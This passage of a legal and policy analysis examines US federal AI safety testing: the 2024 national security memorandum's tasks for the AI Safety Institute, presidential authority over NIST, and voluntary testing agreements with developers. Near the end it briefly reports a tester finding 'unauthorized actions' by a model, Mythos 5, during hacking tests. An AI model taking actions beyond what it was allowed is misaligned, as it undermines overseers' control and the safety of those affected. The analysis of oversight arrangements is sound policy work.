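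A new statute would not remove every legal obstacle. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that restricting a model's open release, or access to it over the internet, would be a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before it takes place. Courts are especially suspicious of such restrictions. A company that had to wait for the government's test results before a release could therefore bring a First Amendment challenge, though Mark and Scher think the amendment probably does not protect model weights themselves.

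The government would also have needed detailed rules on which models to test, how much access testers would get, how long they could take and how a company could appeal. The bureau took more than ten months to propose its much simpler reporting rule.

Protecting trade secrets would have been harder still. Section 705 restricts the disclosure of confidential information that companies submit, and the bureau promised to apply that protection to their reports. But a working copy of an unreleased model is far more valuable to a thief than written answers. Mace said at the hearing that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before, and asked the four witnesses whether Commerce could keep AI companies' secrets from foreign adversaries. Two said no, Turner Lee said yes, and Huddleston called for more discussion of cybersecurity.

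### Legal reasons and policy reasons

The administration also had practical reasons to prefer voluntary testing. Developers know their models best, and they would probably share less with testers who could punish them. Several leading companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. NIST was used to working by agreement, and under section 4.1 it was to promote "consensus industry standards". *The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw, 2025) describes the administration's wider approach as one of voluntary standards, frameworks and agreements.

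Voluntary testing was also faster. The institute announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on August 29, 2024, 13 days before the bureau published its proposed reporting rule. But developers could refuse to take part, and those with the most to hide had the strongest reason to refuse.

These policy reasons do not explain everything, because the administration was willing to compel companies when it thought it had a statute to rely on. It had no clear statute for delaying a release or ordering a fix, so the law left it little choice on those points. Whether it could have compelled access to models is less clear. It could have tried the inspection clause in section 705, and it probably chose not to out of both legal caution and a preference for cooperation. The order left the question of mandatory testing for later. It asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of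 regulating models that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, "including requirements for safety evaluations".

### Revocation

The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports from developers and removed the order that the bureau's proposed rule was meant to carry out. Section 705 remained in force, so a later administration could send out another survey without Biden's order.

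The immediate legal effect on the institute was smaller. NIST lost the presidential instructions in section 4.1 but kept its statutory authority to study and test AI systems. The order had not created the institute. Trump also left in place the 2024 memorandum, which Biden's staff had drafted as section 4.8 of the order required.

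## What the October 2024 memorandum told the institute to do

The 2023 order did not mention the AI Safety Institute, but the 2024 memorandum assigned it tasks and a schedule. Nearly all of these provisions are in section 3.3 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The section places duties on the institute and other federal agencies but none on AI companies. Subsection (c) describes both the institute's unclassified testing and other agencies' classified testing as voluntary.

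These were the main duties, with deadlines counted from October 24, 2024:

| Clause | Who had to act | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3(c) | Commerce, through the institute | Be developers' primary contact for voluntary testing; build an "enduring capability" to lead unclassified tests before release | None |
| 3.3(e)(i) | The institute | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release | April 22, 2025 |
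| 3.3(e)(ii) | The institute | Issue guidance for developers on testing models and managing their risks | April 22, 2025 |
| 3.3(e)(iii) | The institute | Develop or recommend benchmarks for general abilities | April 22, 2025 |
| 3.3(e)(iv) | The institute | Be the primary channel for telling a developer that its model is dangerous | None |
| 3.3(e)(v) | The institute | Report to the president | July 21, 2025, then at least yearly |
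| 3.3(f)(i) | Every agency that conducts or funds AI safety tests | Share the results with the institute | 30 days after each test |
| 3.3(f)(ii) | National Security Agency (NSA) | Build classified testing for hacking risks | February 21, 2025 |
| 3.3(f)(iii) | Energy Department | Seek to build testing for nuclear and radiological risks | February 21, 2025 |
| 3.3(g)(i) | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Plan classified testing for chemical and biological risks | May 22, 2025 |

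### The institute's own tasks

Subsection (c) made the institute industry's primary contact in the government for one purpose, "to facilitate voluntary pre- and post-public deployment testing" of frontier models. CSIS also read the clause this way. A company that wanted to discuss export controls or sell software to the Pentagon had no reason to go through the institute, and other agencies remained free to talk to developers about testing. The White House fact sheet left out the limit to testing and simply called the institute industry's primary contact in the government.

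Subsection (c) also told Commerce to establish a lasting ability to lead unclassified testing "on behalf of the United States Government". The tests had to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, models' ability to act autonomously and, where appropriate, risks to civil rights, such as invasions of privacy and discrimination. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, welcomed this task's permanence in *Noteworthy* (2024), the center's line-by-line commentary on the memorandum. He contrasted the task with the many one-time reports and initiatives in the 2023 order.

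The institute's most concrete task was to test at least two models before release, but it only had to "pursue" the tests, "subject to private sector cooperation". If every developer had refused, it could have complied just by asking. If a developer agreed, the institute had to examine whether the model could help hackers, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts by itself, or automate the creation of other models with those abilities. It then had to send feedback on the risks to the developer and the president's national security adviser, and to other agencies as appropriate. The testing clause covers only testing before release, although Covington, a law firm, told clients that the two models would be tested both before and after.

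The guidance for developers had to explain how to measure dangerous capabilities, prevent misuse and check whether safeguards worked. It also had to address more ordinary harms, such as using a model to harass or impersonate someone. Companies could ignore the guidance, but under subsection (g), federal agencies that released their own models trained substantially on biological or chemical data were to follow the relevant guidance "as appropriate and feasible".

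The benchmarks were for science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning. These abilities are not dangerous in themselves, but Withers found the broad scope encouraging. Models at the time struggled to pursue a goal over long periods, and Withers expected that overcoming this weakness could transform autonomous hacking and weapons research. A test limited to known dangers might miss such a change.

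Clause (e)(iv) applied when the institute or another agency determined that a model's capabilities "could be used to harm public safety significantly". The institute would then be the primary channel for giving the developer the findings and any recommended fixes. The clause covered both released and unreleased models, whether or not their developers had volunteered for testing. But it did not define significant harm, set a deadline for a warning or expressly require officials to give one. It mainly settled which office would contact the developer. The developer did not have to reply, fix the problem or delay the release.

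The annual report to the president had to summarize the safety assessments that the institute had conducted or received. It also had to state whether the institute had considered fixes necessary, how well any fixes had worked, and whether the testing methods were adequate. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, noted in the online law and policy journal Just Security that the memorandum required no reports to Congress. NIST's statutory duty to keep two congressional committees informed filled part of that gap, but only for NIST's own work.

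### How the agencies divided the work

The main thing other agencies owed the institute was to share their test results with it within 30 days. This duty covered tests that an agency paid for as well as those it ran. It had a large exception, because agencies had to share results only in ways "consistent with applicable protections for classified and controlled information". The NSA's findings on hacking would probably be among the most useful to the institute and among the hardest to share. To use them, the institute would need staff with security clearances. Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024) reported that agencies would have to hire experts quickly and get them cleared while private companies were investing heavily in the same field.

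Responsibility for testing depended on the type of risk and on whether the work was classified. The institute led unclassified tests for hacking risks, and the NSA had to build classified ones through its AI Security Center. The Energy Department led both classified and unclassified tests for nuclear risks. It had to test a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. The department had to test the model largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is extra training that can strengthen particular abilities.

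The Energy Department also had to send the president its own annual assessment, with recommendations on whether corrective action was needed. These could concern the protection of secret nuclear data under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the only act of Congress that section 3.3 names. On that subject, officials could have pointed a developer to an existing law, not just government advice.

The arrangements for biological and chemical weapons were less settled, because the memorandum put the institute in charge of the unclassified tests but put no agency in charge of the classified ones. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute had to draw up a roadmap together, including safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. The Energy Department also had to start a pilot project. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government’s Role in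 AI Development*, a Lawfare summary by Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024), describes Homeland Security as responsible for these threats, but the memorandum gives it a supporting role, supplying expertise and helping to interpret results.

Withers explained that unclassified tests would not be enough because a model can become much more capable when its user has high-quality data on a specific task. Governments hold much of the relevant data on weapons and hacking, so a test without that data may underestimate what a foreign government could do with the model.

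Subsection (d) kept the institute out of the government's own decisions about using AI. Agencies could still test any model they were considering buying, even before its release. If they wanted a model for national security purposes, they had to evaluate it themselves under a separate framework that the White House published the same day. According to Parrish and colleagues, the American Civil Liberties Union complained that this left national security agencies "to police themselves". The institute could not independently check these evaluations because the memorandum excluded them from its responsibilities.

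### A model with a suspected hacking ability

Suppose a developer planned to release a model in six weeks, and its staff suspected the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. If the developer agreed to testing, the institute would run unclassified tests and send feedback to the developer and the national security adviser.

The NSA could also run classified tests, but it would need access to the model. The memorandum told the Energy Department to set up the technical and legal means of transferring companies' models to its facilities, but it gave the NSA no such instruction. The NSA would probably have to get access through an agreement with the developer. If it then took four weeks to finish its tests, it would have another 30 days to send the institute its results, and the developer could release the model on schedule before they arrived.

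If the NSA found a serious danger, the institute would be the primary channel for telling the developer. Unless the developer had staff with the right clearances, it might get only a general warning and some recommended fixes, without the evidence behind them. Under the memorandum, the developer could then strengthen the safeguards, postpone the release or go ahead as planned.

If a developer refused testing, the institute would have nothing to examine before the release. Afterward, the institute or the NSA could test the public version and send a warning through the same channel, but by then hackers would also have access to the model. If the company had published the model's weights, it could not fix copies people had already downloaded.

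If the Pentagon also wanted to buy the model, it would do its own evaluation. The institute would have no say in that decision, although the Pentagon would arguably have to share any safety results with it within 30 days.

### What was new

Much of the testing program was already under way. The institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST had published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models in July. Two more tests in six months would therefore have added modestly to the institute's work.

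Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), saw a bigger change. In CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, Shea-Blymyer wrote that the institute's work had so far been limited to guidance and best practices, and that the memorandum added technical research and coordination with industry and other agencies. That account overlooks the August agreements, which already provided for research and testing with companies.

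Shea-Blymyer's claim about coordination within the government was better supported. Before the memorandum, the institute tested models under its own agreements. The memorandum told it to lead unclassified testing for the whole government, collect other agencies' results, pass on their warnings and report to the president every year. NIST's statutes gave the least support to these parts of the role. Shea-Blymyer counted eight tasks due within a year for which the institute was fully or partly responsible.

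The designation gave the institute a central position but no power over developers and very little over other agencies. The law firm Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness* (2024) overstated the change by calling it a "coronation".

### What analysts praised and found missing

Early reactions to the institute's role were mostly favorable. The Center for Data Innovation's *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* (2024) ranked as strongest the group of measures in the memorandum that included the testing role. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a technology trade group, also praised the institute's prominence, according to Parrish and colleagues. The arrangement gave companies a technical contact in the government without new obligations, so they had reason to like it.

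People who wanted stronger oversight complained mainly about the lack of obligations. *Four Takeaways from the US National Security Memorandum and Framework*, by the George Mason University scholars Shehu, Kirkpatrick and Singh (2024), warned that competitive pressure could lead some companies to take part and others to stay away, and said a voluntary system would need both incentives and penalties. The *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, approved of strengthening the AI Safety Institute but called for "compulsory requirements for safe AI".

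A reporter had raised the same point the evening before the release, asking whether the administration wanted to make companies' voluntary commitments binding. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), a senior official replied that the administration was still working with Congress on AI proposals, and that the memorandum was mainly about "making commitments ourselves as a government". That reply explains why the memorandum set no duties for companies, but it does not address the scholars' concern about developers that decline to take part.

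In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, national security adviser Jake Sullivan (2024) made the administration's case for testing, saying that private companies were leading the development of AI and that people would not adopt American systems they did not trust. He compared safety testing to early railroad standards, which had let trains run faster because people had more confidence in them. The argument is more persuasive for agencies and customers deciding whether to use a model than for a developer racing a competitor to release one, because a delay may hurt that developer while the whole industry benefits from greater trust.

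The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had a different worry. Its *Implications of Biden's national security memorandum for artificial intelligence* advised readers to watch the AI Safety Institute's larger security role carefully, especially because the Commerce Department would have a part in "national security applications". Brandon Pugh, who directed R Street's cybersecurity policy work, added in Just Security that a body outside the national security agencies would coordinate many of the requirements, and that the government should avoid restricting industry too much. Subsection (d) partly addresses this concern by leaving decisions about military and intelligence uses to the agencies concerned. The concern is stronger for the warnings, because a civilian office would be explaining the NSA's conclusions to companies. A later R Street Institute analysis (2024) was more favorable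 and counted the AI Safety Institute's role in passing on recommendations among the measures that would make AI more resilient.

Shea-Blymyer objected on more practical grounds that the memorandum did not clearly divide responsibilities between the institute and expert agencies such as the NSA, and that the institute might end up handling complaints from vendors whose products another agency had stopped using. The memorandum gives the institute no role in such disputes, but companies that had read only the fact sheet could easily have thought otherwise. Shea-Blymyer also warned that the new tasks fell on an office without "significant funding and staff".

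The memorandum provided no new money, and its tasks depended on what Congress appropriated. Sullivan acknowledged the problem and said the administration wanted to work with Congress to make sure the memorandum's requirements "are funded", citing strong signs of support from both parties. The trade group ITI, which had praised the institute's new prominence, also wanted Congress to act. In a letter to Congress that month, ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), joined by companies and other groups, asked for legislation and resources to give "much needed certainty" to NIST's role.

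Another weakness was that every deadline in the table fell after Biden's term ended on January 20, 2025. The earliest was February 21, and the institute's own deadlines began in April. Vivek Chilukuri, who directed CNAS's technology program, pointed out the day after the memorandum's release that any deadline after January 20 would depend on the next administration "choosing to take up the baton".

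## How far a president can direct a standards agency by memorandum

The 2024 memorandum was a president's instruction to his own officials, so its force depended on how far the law lets a president direct them. That authority is less clear over NIST than over the Army, because Congress gave NIST's powers to the secretary of commerce and NIST's director, not to the president. Lawyers have disagreed since at least 1823 about whether a president may make a decision that Congress has assigned to someone else. The dispute hardly affected the institute's early work, since all the officials involved were willing to follow the memorandum. It would matter if an official refused an order, or if a president tried to dictate what the testers reported.

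### Article II and the steel mills

Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president, who must take care that officials faithfully execute the laws. It also lets the president demand written opinions from the heads of departments. Most lawyers agree that these clauses allow a president to consult officials, ask them for reports and press them toward a policy. The clauses do not specify whether the president may also make decisions for those officials.

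The leading case on presidential power also involved the Commerce Department. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress had given him the power to do so.

Courts have since relied mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a president's power depends on Congress's position. The power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had chosen other ways of handling labor disputes.

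The institute's testing had a much stronger legal basis because Congress had authorized NIST to study AI systems. A president who told NIST to test models with their developers' consent was therefore asking for work that Congress had approved. The remaining difficulty was that Congress had given the authority to officials without mentioning the president.

### Whether a president may decide for an officer

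In *Presidential Administration*, Kagan (2001) used the steel case to ask whether Truman could have made the decision himself if Congress had given the secretary of commerce the power to seize property in some circumstances.

Elena Kagan, a former Clinton White House official who is now a Supreme Court justice, argued that a president can usually direct the decisions of executive branch officials. When a statute gives an official discretion, she would read it as leaving the final decision to the president. She accepted that Congress could override this rule of interpretation by reserving a decision for the official alone. She also did not apply the rule to independent agencies, whose heads Congress had protected from being fired at will.

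Kagan's reasons were partly practical. Voters can see what a president does more easily than what a bureau does, and a president has to think about a national electorate. Kagan therefore preferred open directives to quiet influence. Ronald Reagan's staff had often tried to hide their influence over agencies, while Bill Clinton gave agencies public instructions and took responsibility for the results. Biden published the 2024 memorandum except for a classified annex. By Kagan's standard, the memorandum was a better way to direct the institute than the informal reporting to the White House that former officials described in 2026.

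Peter Strauss, a Columbia law professor, took the opposite view in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?* (2007). He argued that when Congress gives a decision to a particular official, that choice is part of the law the president must faithfully execute. Congress put the national parks under the Interior Department and the national forests under the Agriculture Department, and a president has to respect that division. He also noted that the Constitution lets a president ask department heads for opinions about their duties but does not say that the president may command how they perform them.

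Nineteenth-century attorneys general disagreed on the same point. In 1823 William Wirt advised President James Monroe that a president who performed a duty assigned to another officer would violate the law. In 1855 Caleb Cushing advised President Franklin Pierce that no department head could lawfully act against the president's will.

Strauss's position leaves some room for the 2024 memorandum, because he thought the president had a stronger claim to decide in foreign relations, military affairs and the coordination of agencies whose mandates might conflict. Dividing tests for weapons risks among the institute, the Energy Department and the NSA fits those categories fairly well. Choosing benchmarks for a commercial chatbot's coding ability looks more like ordinary domestic administration, where Strauss would leave the decision to the responsible official.

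In *The President's Statutory Powers to Administer the Laws*, Stack (2006) relies on the wording of statutes. Congress has often made officials' powers expressly subject to the president's control. Stack infers that when a statute contains no such condition, the president has no power to direct the official. Stack concludes that a directive without independent support in the Constitution can legally bind officials only if a statute grants power to the president by name.

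The Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, while NIST's main statutes name the secretary and the director. If the act covered AI developers at all, Biden's disputed instruction to collect reports from them had a firmer formal basis under Stack's rule than the uncontroversial instruction to have NIST write testing guidelines.

Kovacs (2021), in *From Presidential Administration to Bureaucratic Dictatorship*, objected that Kagan's way of reading statutes bypassed the constitutional objections to a president usurping power. The criticism is fair, because the constitutional problem disappears only if one assumes that Congress meant the president to decide. Barron (2008), in *From Takeover to Merger*, called Strauss's critique persuasive but turned to other legal questions raised by the politicization of agencies. The administrative law scholar Jerry Mashaw inferred a more modest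 power from the Constitution's text. Unless a statute provides otherwise, he argued, a president may make sure that officials act lawfully. That power would let a president stop NIST from breaking a statute, but would not obviously let the president choose among lawful ways of testing a model.

Strauss and Stack better explain why Congress names particular officials. But Kagan's account is closer to how government works, because officials the president can fire rarely refuse a direct instruction.

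### What the Supreme Court changed in 2026

*Trump v. Slaughter* concerned the president's power to fire officials, not to instruct them. In March 2025, Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving any of the reasons that the statute required. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect commissioners from such firings.

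The ruling helped the president's side, though it did not answer Kagan's question. Kagan had explained that the conventional view, which denied presidents the power to command officials, drew on cases like *Humphrey's Executor*. If Congress could stop a president from firing an official, it could presumably also stop the president from making the official's decisions. That inference has now lost most of its support. The majority also wrote that executive officers "exercise the President's power, not their own". If that is true of every choice a statute gives an official, it is hard to see why the president could not make those choices.

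Opponents of broad presidential control still have an argument. The Court based its 2026 decision on *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 case about firing a postmaster, but in *Myers* the Court allowed that Congress might assign some duties so specifically to one officer that a president could not necessarily overrule the officer's judgment. The 2026 majority also cited *Youngstown* as a reminder that a president is "not all powerful".

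In practice, a president's power to fire officials may matter more than the power to give them orders. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, wrote that presidents could now effectively exercise the powers Congress gave independent agencies. An official can still refuse an order, but the president can then replace the official with someone who will carry it out. Kagan had seen some value in making the president bear the burden of that removal. She dissented in 2026, although the majority quoted her 2001 article.

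The decision changed little for NIST directly, because NIST's director already had no protection against being fired. The majority rejected Slaughter's argument partly because it would let Congress "commandeer" agencies, including the Commerce Department.

### Who holds NIST's powers

The president appoints NIST's director with the Senate's consent. The statute sets no fixed term and does not limit the reasons for removal. The secretary holds NIST's general functions and acts through the director, while the AI section explicitly gives the director several powers. Department orders specify what the director may do. The director assigns work to laboratories and offices such as the institute, and can reassign it.

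The 2024 memorandum left NIST's director out of that chain. In the testing section of the 2023 order, Biden had addressed the secretary of commerce acting through the director, as the main statute does. In the memorandum's clause on industry's primary contact, the White House instead addressed Commerce "acting through the AI Safety Institute". The difference was harmless while the director supported the work. If a director had refused, the administration would have had to persuade or replace the director, because the memorandum could not have made the institute's head a legal substitute.

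The president's power to fire the institute's director is a little less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not decide whether a president can directly fire "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. If the director is an inferior officer, the president might have to ask the secretary to do the firing, and the secretary would probably agree in order to keep their own job.

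NIST therefore has no legal independence from the president, though Congress could give it a little. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still impose procedures on agencies or take back powers it has given them. It could, for example, require NIST to publish its test methods before using them. The Supreme Court also said that Congress may set up independent bodies to help with its own work. An office that tested models only to inform Congress might qualify, but it would be very different from the one in Commerce.

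NIST has a reputation for neutrality. Companies and foreign governments use its measurements because they expect the numbers to be the same under any administration. That expectation is a norm, and no statute stops a president from choosing NIST's research priorities. A similar norm failed in 2019 at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, another science agency in the Commerce Department. Under pressure from the department's leadership, the agency issued an unsigned statement backing Trump's claim that Hurricane Dorian had threatened Alabama. A review found that the agency's acting head had violated its scientific integrity policy, but he kept his job.

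A president has less power over agency work that Congress has required. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court held that an official with a mandatory statutory duty must follow the law rather than the president's direction, and Kagan accepted that limit. Congress told NIST to develop a risk management framework for AI, so a president could not have ordered it to refuse. Most of the provisions that supported model testing allowed the work without requiring it, so they did not offer that protection.

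### What a president could order NIST to do

A presidential order is easiest to defend when it tells NIST to use a power it already has. NIST could already test models with their developers' consent when Biden told the institute to pursue tests of two, so his order settled what the institute would do first. Strauss could accept the order as guidance to officials who then made their own decision, and Kagan could accept it as a command.

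Orders about test results are harder cases. If a president told NIST's director to report that a favored company's model had passed a hacking test it had failed, Kagan's theory would not justify the order. A president who takes over an official's decision must stay within the limits of the statute, and none of NIST's statutes allows anyone to falsify a measurement. An order to keep the result secret would be harder to resist, because publication is largely optional. Under Kagan's reading, the president could decide whether to publish. Under Strauss's, the director would decide, but the president could fire a director who published it anyway.

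Presidents also have good authority to tell agencies how to work together. Without a presidential instruction, the NSA had little reason to send its test results to an office in Commerce, and the secretary of commerce could not have made it do so. But this authority does not let presidents move functions between departments. Congress once allowed them to do that by submitting a plan, but that power expired in 1984. Biden could therefore tell the Energy Department to share its findings with the institute, but he could not transfer the department's powers over nuclear secrets to NIST.

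Spending is subject to stricter rules. The 1809 Purpose Statute requires officials to use appropriations only for the purposes for which Congress made them. Since Congress does not list every purchase, GAO considers an expense proper if it is reasonably connected to the appropriation, no other law forbids it, and Congress has not provided for it elsewhere. NIST could rent computing time to test a model's hacking ability, because Congress funds it to measure AI systems, but it could not rent secure offices for NSA analysts to do their own work, because the NSA has its own budget. A president's instruction would not change either result.

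The Antideficiency Act bars officials from spending or committing more than Congress has appropriated, and from committing money before Congress provides it. Officials who break this rule can lose their jobs, and a knowing and willful violation is a crime. If a president ordered $30 million of tests when NIST had $10 million available for them, the director would have to run fewer tests, find other NIST funds that could lawfully pay for the rest, or wait for Congress. NIST could not take the money from the Pentagon, because moving funds between appropriations requires statutory permission. But under the Economy Act, the Pentagon could pay NIST to run tests that the Pentagon needed.

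A president who wants less testing has more freedom. Congress set only an upper limit on the center's 2026 funding, so the administration could shrink the center and spend the money on other AI research at NIST. To cancel the money altogether, it would have to ask Congress under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974.

A president cannot bind a company by giving an order to NIST, and would need another statute to do so. Even on Kagan's view, the president gets only the powers that Congress gave the official, and those do not include a power to demand a model. An order to compel a company through NIST would probably fall into the category where Jackson considered presidential power weakest, because Congress based the AI section on voluntary cooperation.

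The government has more leverage over companies that want its business. Presidents have long used a 1949 procurement law to set conditions for contractors, although several courts blocked Biden's 2021 attempt to use it to require COVID-19 vaccinations. Biden did not make the institute's tests a condition of selling AI to the government.

### Section 8 and the missing recital

The memorandum ends with three limits that are standard in modern presidential directives. Section 8 preserves "the authority granted by law" to departments and their heads. It makes the memorandum subject to "applicable law" and "the availability of appropriations". It also provides that the memorandum creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

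The words on existing authority fit Strauss's view better than Kagan's, because they leave the secretary and the director with the powers Congress gave them. But they are weak evidence that Biden gave up any power, since presidents with very different views of their own power have used the same language.

Courts have given some weight to clauses that make an order subject to existing law. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld President George W. Bush's order on labor agreements for federally funded construction, partly because agencies had to follow it only as far as the law allowed. In 2018 another appeals court ruled against Trump's order to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, despite similar language, because the order plainly called for something the president had no power to do. The memorandum's testing section was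 more like Bush's order, because the institute could lawfully carry out every task in it, provided it had the money and companies agreed to take part.

The clause on appropriations made no legal difference, because the spending statutes would have applied anyway, but it gave officials a ready explanation for missing a deadline.

Under the clause on enforceable rights, a developer could not use the memorandum to sue for a test of its model, nor could an advocacy group use it to sue over late guidance. Enforcement was up to the White House. Section 6 required Commerce and several other departments to report to the president on their work every year "for at least the next 5 years", and the president could replace officials who had done too little. Despite the clause, a company whose secrets the institute had leaked could still have sued the government under its contract or a statute.

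The 2023 and 2026 orders both open by invoking the president's authority under the Constitution and laws. The memorandum contains no such statement. It starts with a long list of recipients, from the vice president to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, then says it fulfills subsection 4.8 of the 2023 order.

The omission probably had no legal effect, because a president's power does not depend on whether a document recites it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in 2000 that a presidential directive can have the same legal force as an executive order, whatever its form. The form would have mattered more if Biden had been delegating to an official a power that a statute gives specifically to the president, because federal law requires presidents to publish such delegations in the Federal Register. The institute's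 tasks did not depend on any such power.

A smaller problem arose in January 2025, when Trump revoked the 2023 order. Section 7 of the memorandum adopts that order's definitions, so some of the memorandum's terms then depended on an order no longer in effect. The memorandum's instructions remained in force, and it had its own definitions of "AI safety" and "frontier AI model".

### Security work in a standards agency

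Even if a president can lawfully give NIST security work, the work may damage the agency. NIST's guidance is useful because competitors and foreign governments trust it. Under the memorandum, the institute had to send its findings to the national security adviser and pass the NSA's warnings on to developers. A foreign company might reasonably wonder whether NIST would keep quiet about a flaw that American spies wanted to exploit.

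NIST has faced this suspicion before. In 2006 it published a standard that included a method, promoted by the NSA, for generating the random numbers used in encryption. In 2013 news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated that the NSA had deliberately weakened the method. NIST advised people to stop using it and later withdrew it. Outside experts who reviewed the episode in 2014 said NIST needed enough expertise of its own to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary, but they did not tell NIST to stop talking to the NSA.

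Defenders of the institute's role could reply that security was already part of NIST's job. The agency has set encryption standards for the government since the 1970s, and it could hardly write good guidance on protecting AI models without studying how people attack them. Moving the tests to the NSA would not make them more trustworthy, because developers would have to give their unreleased models to an intelligence agency. The memorandum also kept the institute's unclassified tests separate from other agencies' classified ones.

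That reply is convincing for the institute's own tests, whose methods outsiders can examine if NIST publishes them. It is less convincing for the warnings, because a developer without security clearances could not check the evidence and would have to trust that the institute had checked it. The 2014 reviewers' advice suggests that the institute needed staff who could challenge the NSA's conclusions.

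### How a successor could undo the memorandum

The memorandum did not expire when Biden left office. In its 2000 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel also concluded that a presidential directive normally stays in effect until a later president changes it. The institute would therefore keep its tasks if a new administration did nothing.

Shortly before Trump's inauguration, Shaw noted that presidents can generally revoke or rewrite their predecessors' memoranda without permission from Congress. Trump could rescind all of this memorandum, repeal parts of it, or deal with it in an executive order. The National Security Council would typically review the policy first, but he could also informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out some provisions before he signed anything. He did not have to ask for public comment, because the law that requires it applies to agencies, and the Supreme Court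 held in 1992 that the president is not an agency.

Biden had told Commerce to build an "enduring capability" for testing, but he could not make his successor keep it. It would last only with money, staff and the next administration's support. Revoking the memorandum, however, could not repeal NIST's statutes and would not by itself cancel the institute's agreements with companies. The secretary and the director could continue the testing under their existing powers unless the new president also ordered it to stop.

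Shaw thought the testing provisions might survive because, unlike the 2023 order's reporting rules, they placed no obligations on companies. Some conservatives might still object that the provisions focused too much on risk and too little on speeding up the use of AI.

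## The agreements with AI companies that made testing possible

Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute access to their unreleased models by signing agreements with it in August 2024, eight weeks before the memorandum. No statute or presidential directive gave it that access.

### What NIST announced in August 2024

NIST announced both agreements on August 29 in a release titled *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST described each one as a memorandum of understanding that set up a "framework" for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

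NIST did not publish the memoranda, and its release did not specify which models counted as "major", how long before launch the institute would get them, whether it could publish its results, or how either party could end the arrangement.

The prospect of state rules gave the companies their own reason to sign, since they had an interest in showing that a federal arrangement already worked. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) described the agreements as coming amid a growing push for regulation, including a controversial California bill. The bill would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models. The state legislature passed it in the same week as the agreements, and the governor vetoed it a month later. SC Media reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement and thought it important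 "that this happens at the national level".

### Research agreements or looser memoranda

The legal form of these agreements matters because a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) under 15 U.S.C. 3710a carries protections that an ordinary memorandum lacks. The developers' agreements were probably ordinary memoranda. NIST called them memoranda in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted a spokesperson saying the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. When the center signs a CRADA, it calls it one. In March 2026, for example, NIST's *Announcement* (2026) described a "CRADA" with OpenMined, a nonprofit whose software lets evaluators test AI systems while the models or data remain confidential.

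*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the 2024 memoranda as "non-legally binding". Memoranda of understanding usually are, but a document's name does not settle whether it is binding. Section 3710a defines a research agreement by what the parties do, so a memorandum could qualify as one. A memorandum can also contain a binding confidentiality clause or leave the details of each test to a separate contract. Still, on the public evidence, the companies stated that they intended to give access but did not take on a legally enforceable duty.

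Either side could therefore almost certainly withdraw. A research agreement might not have bound them much longer, because such agreements usually let a party leave on short written notice.

A developer can also withhold a particular model without leaving its agreement. In 2026, Anthropic declined to let the UK institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that neither side said the relationship was over. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported unauthorized actions by the previous model, Mythos 5, during hacking tests. Nobody has shown that the report led to the refusal, but a tester that needs a developer's permission to test future models has to consider how the developer will react to unfavorable findings.

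### How a research agreement works

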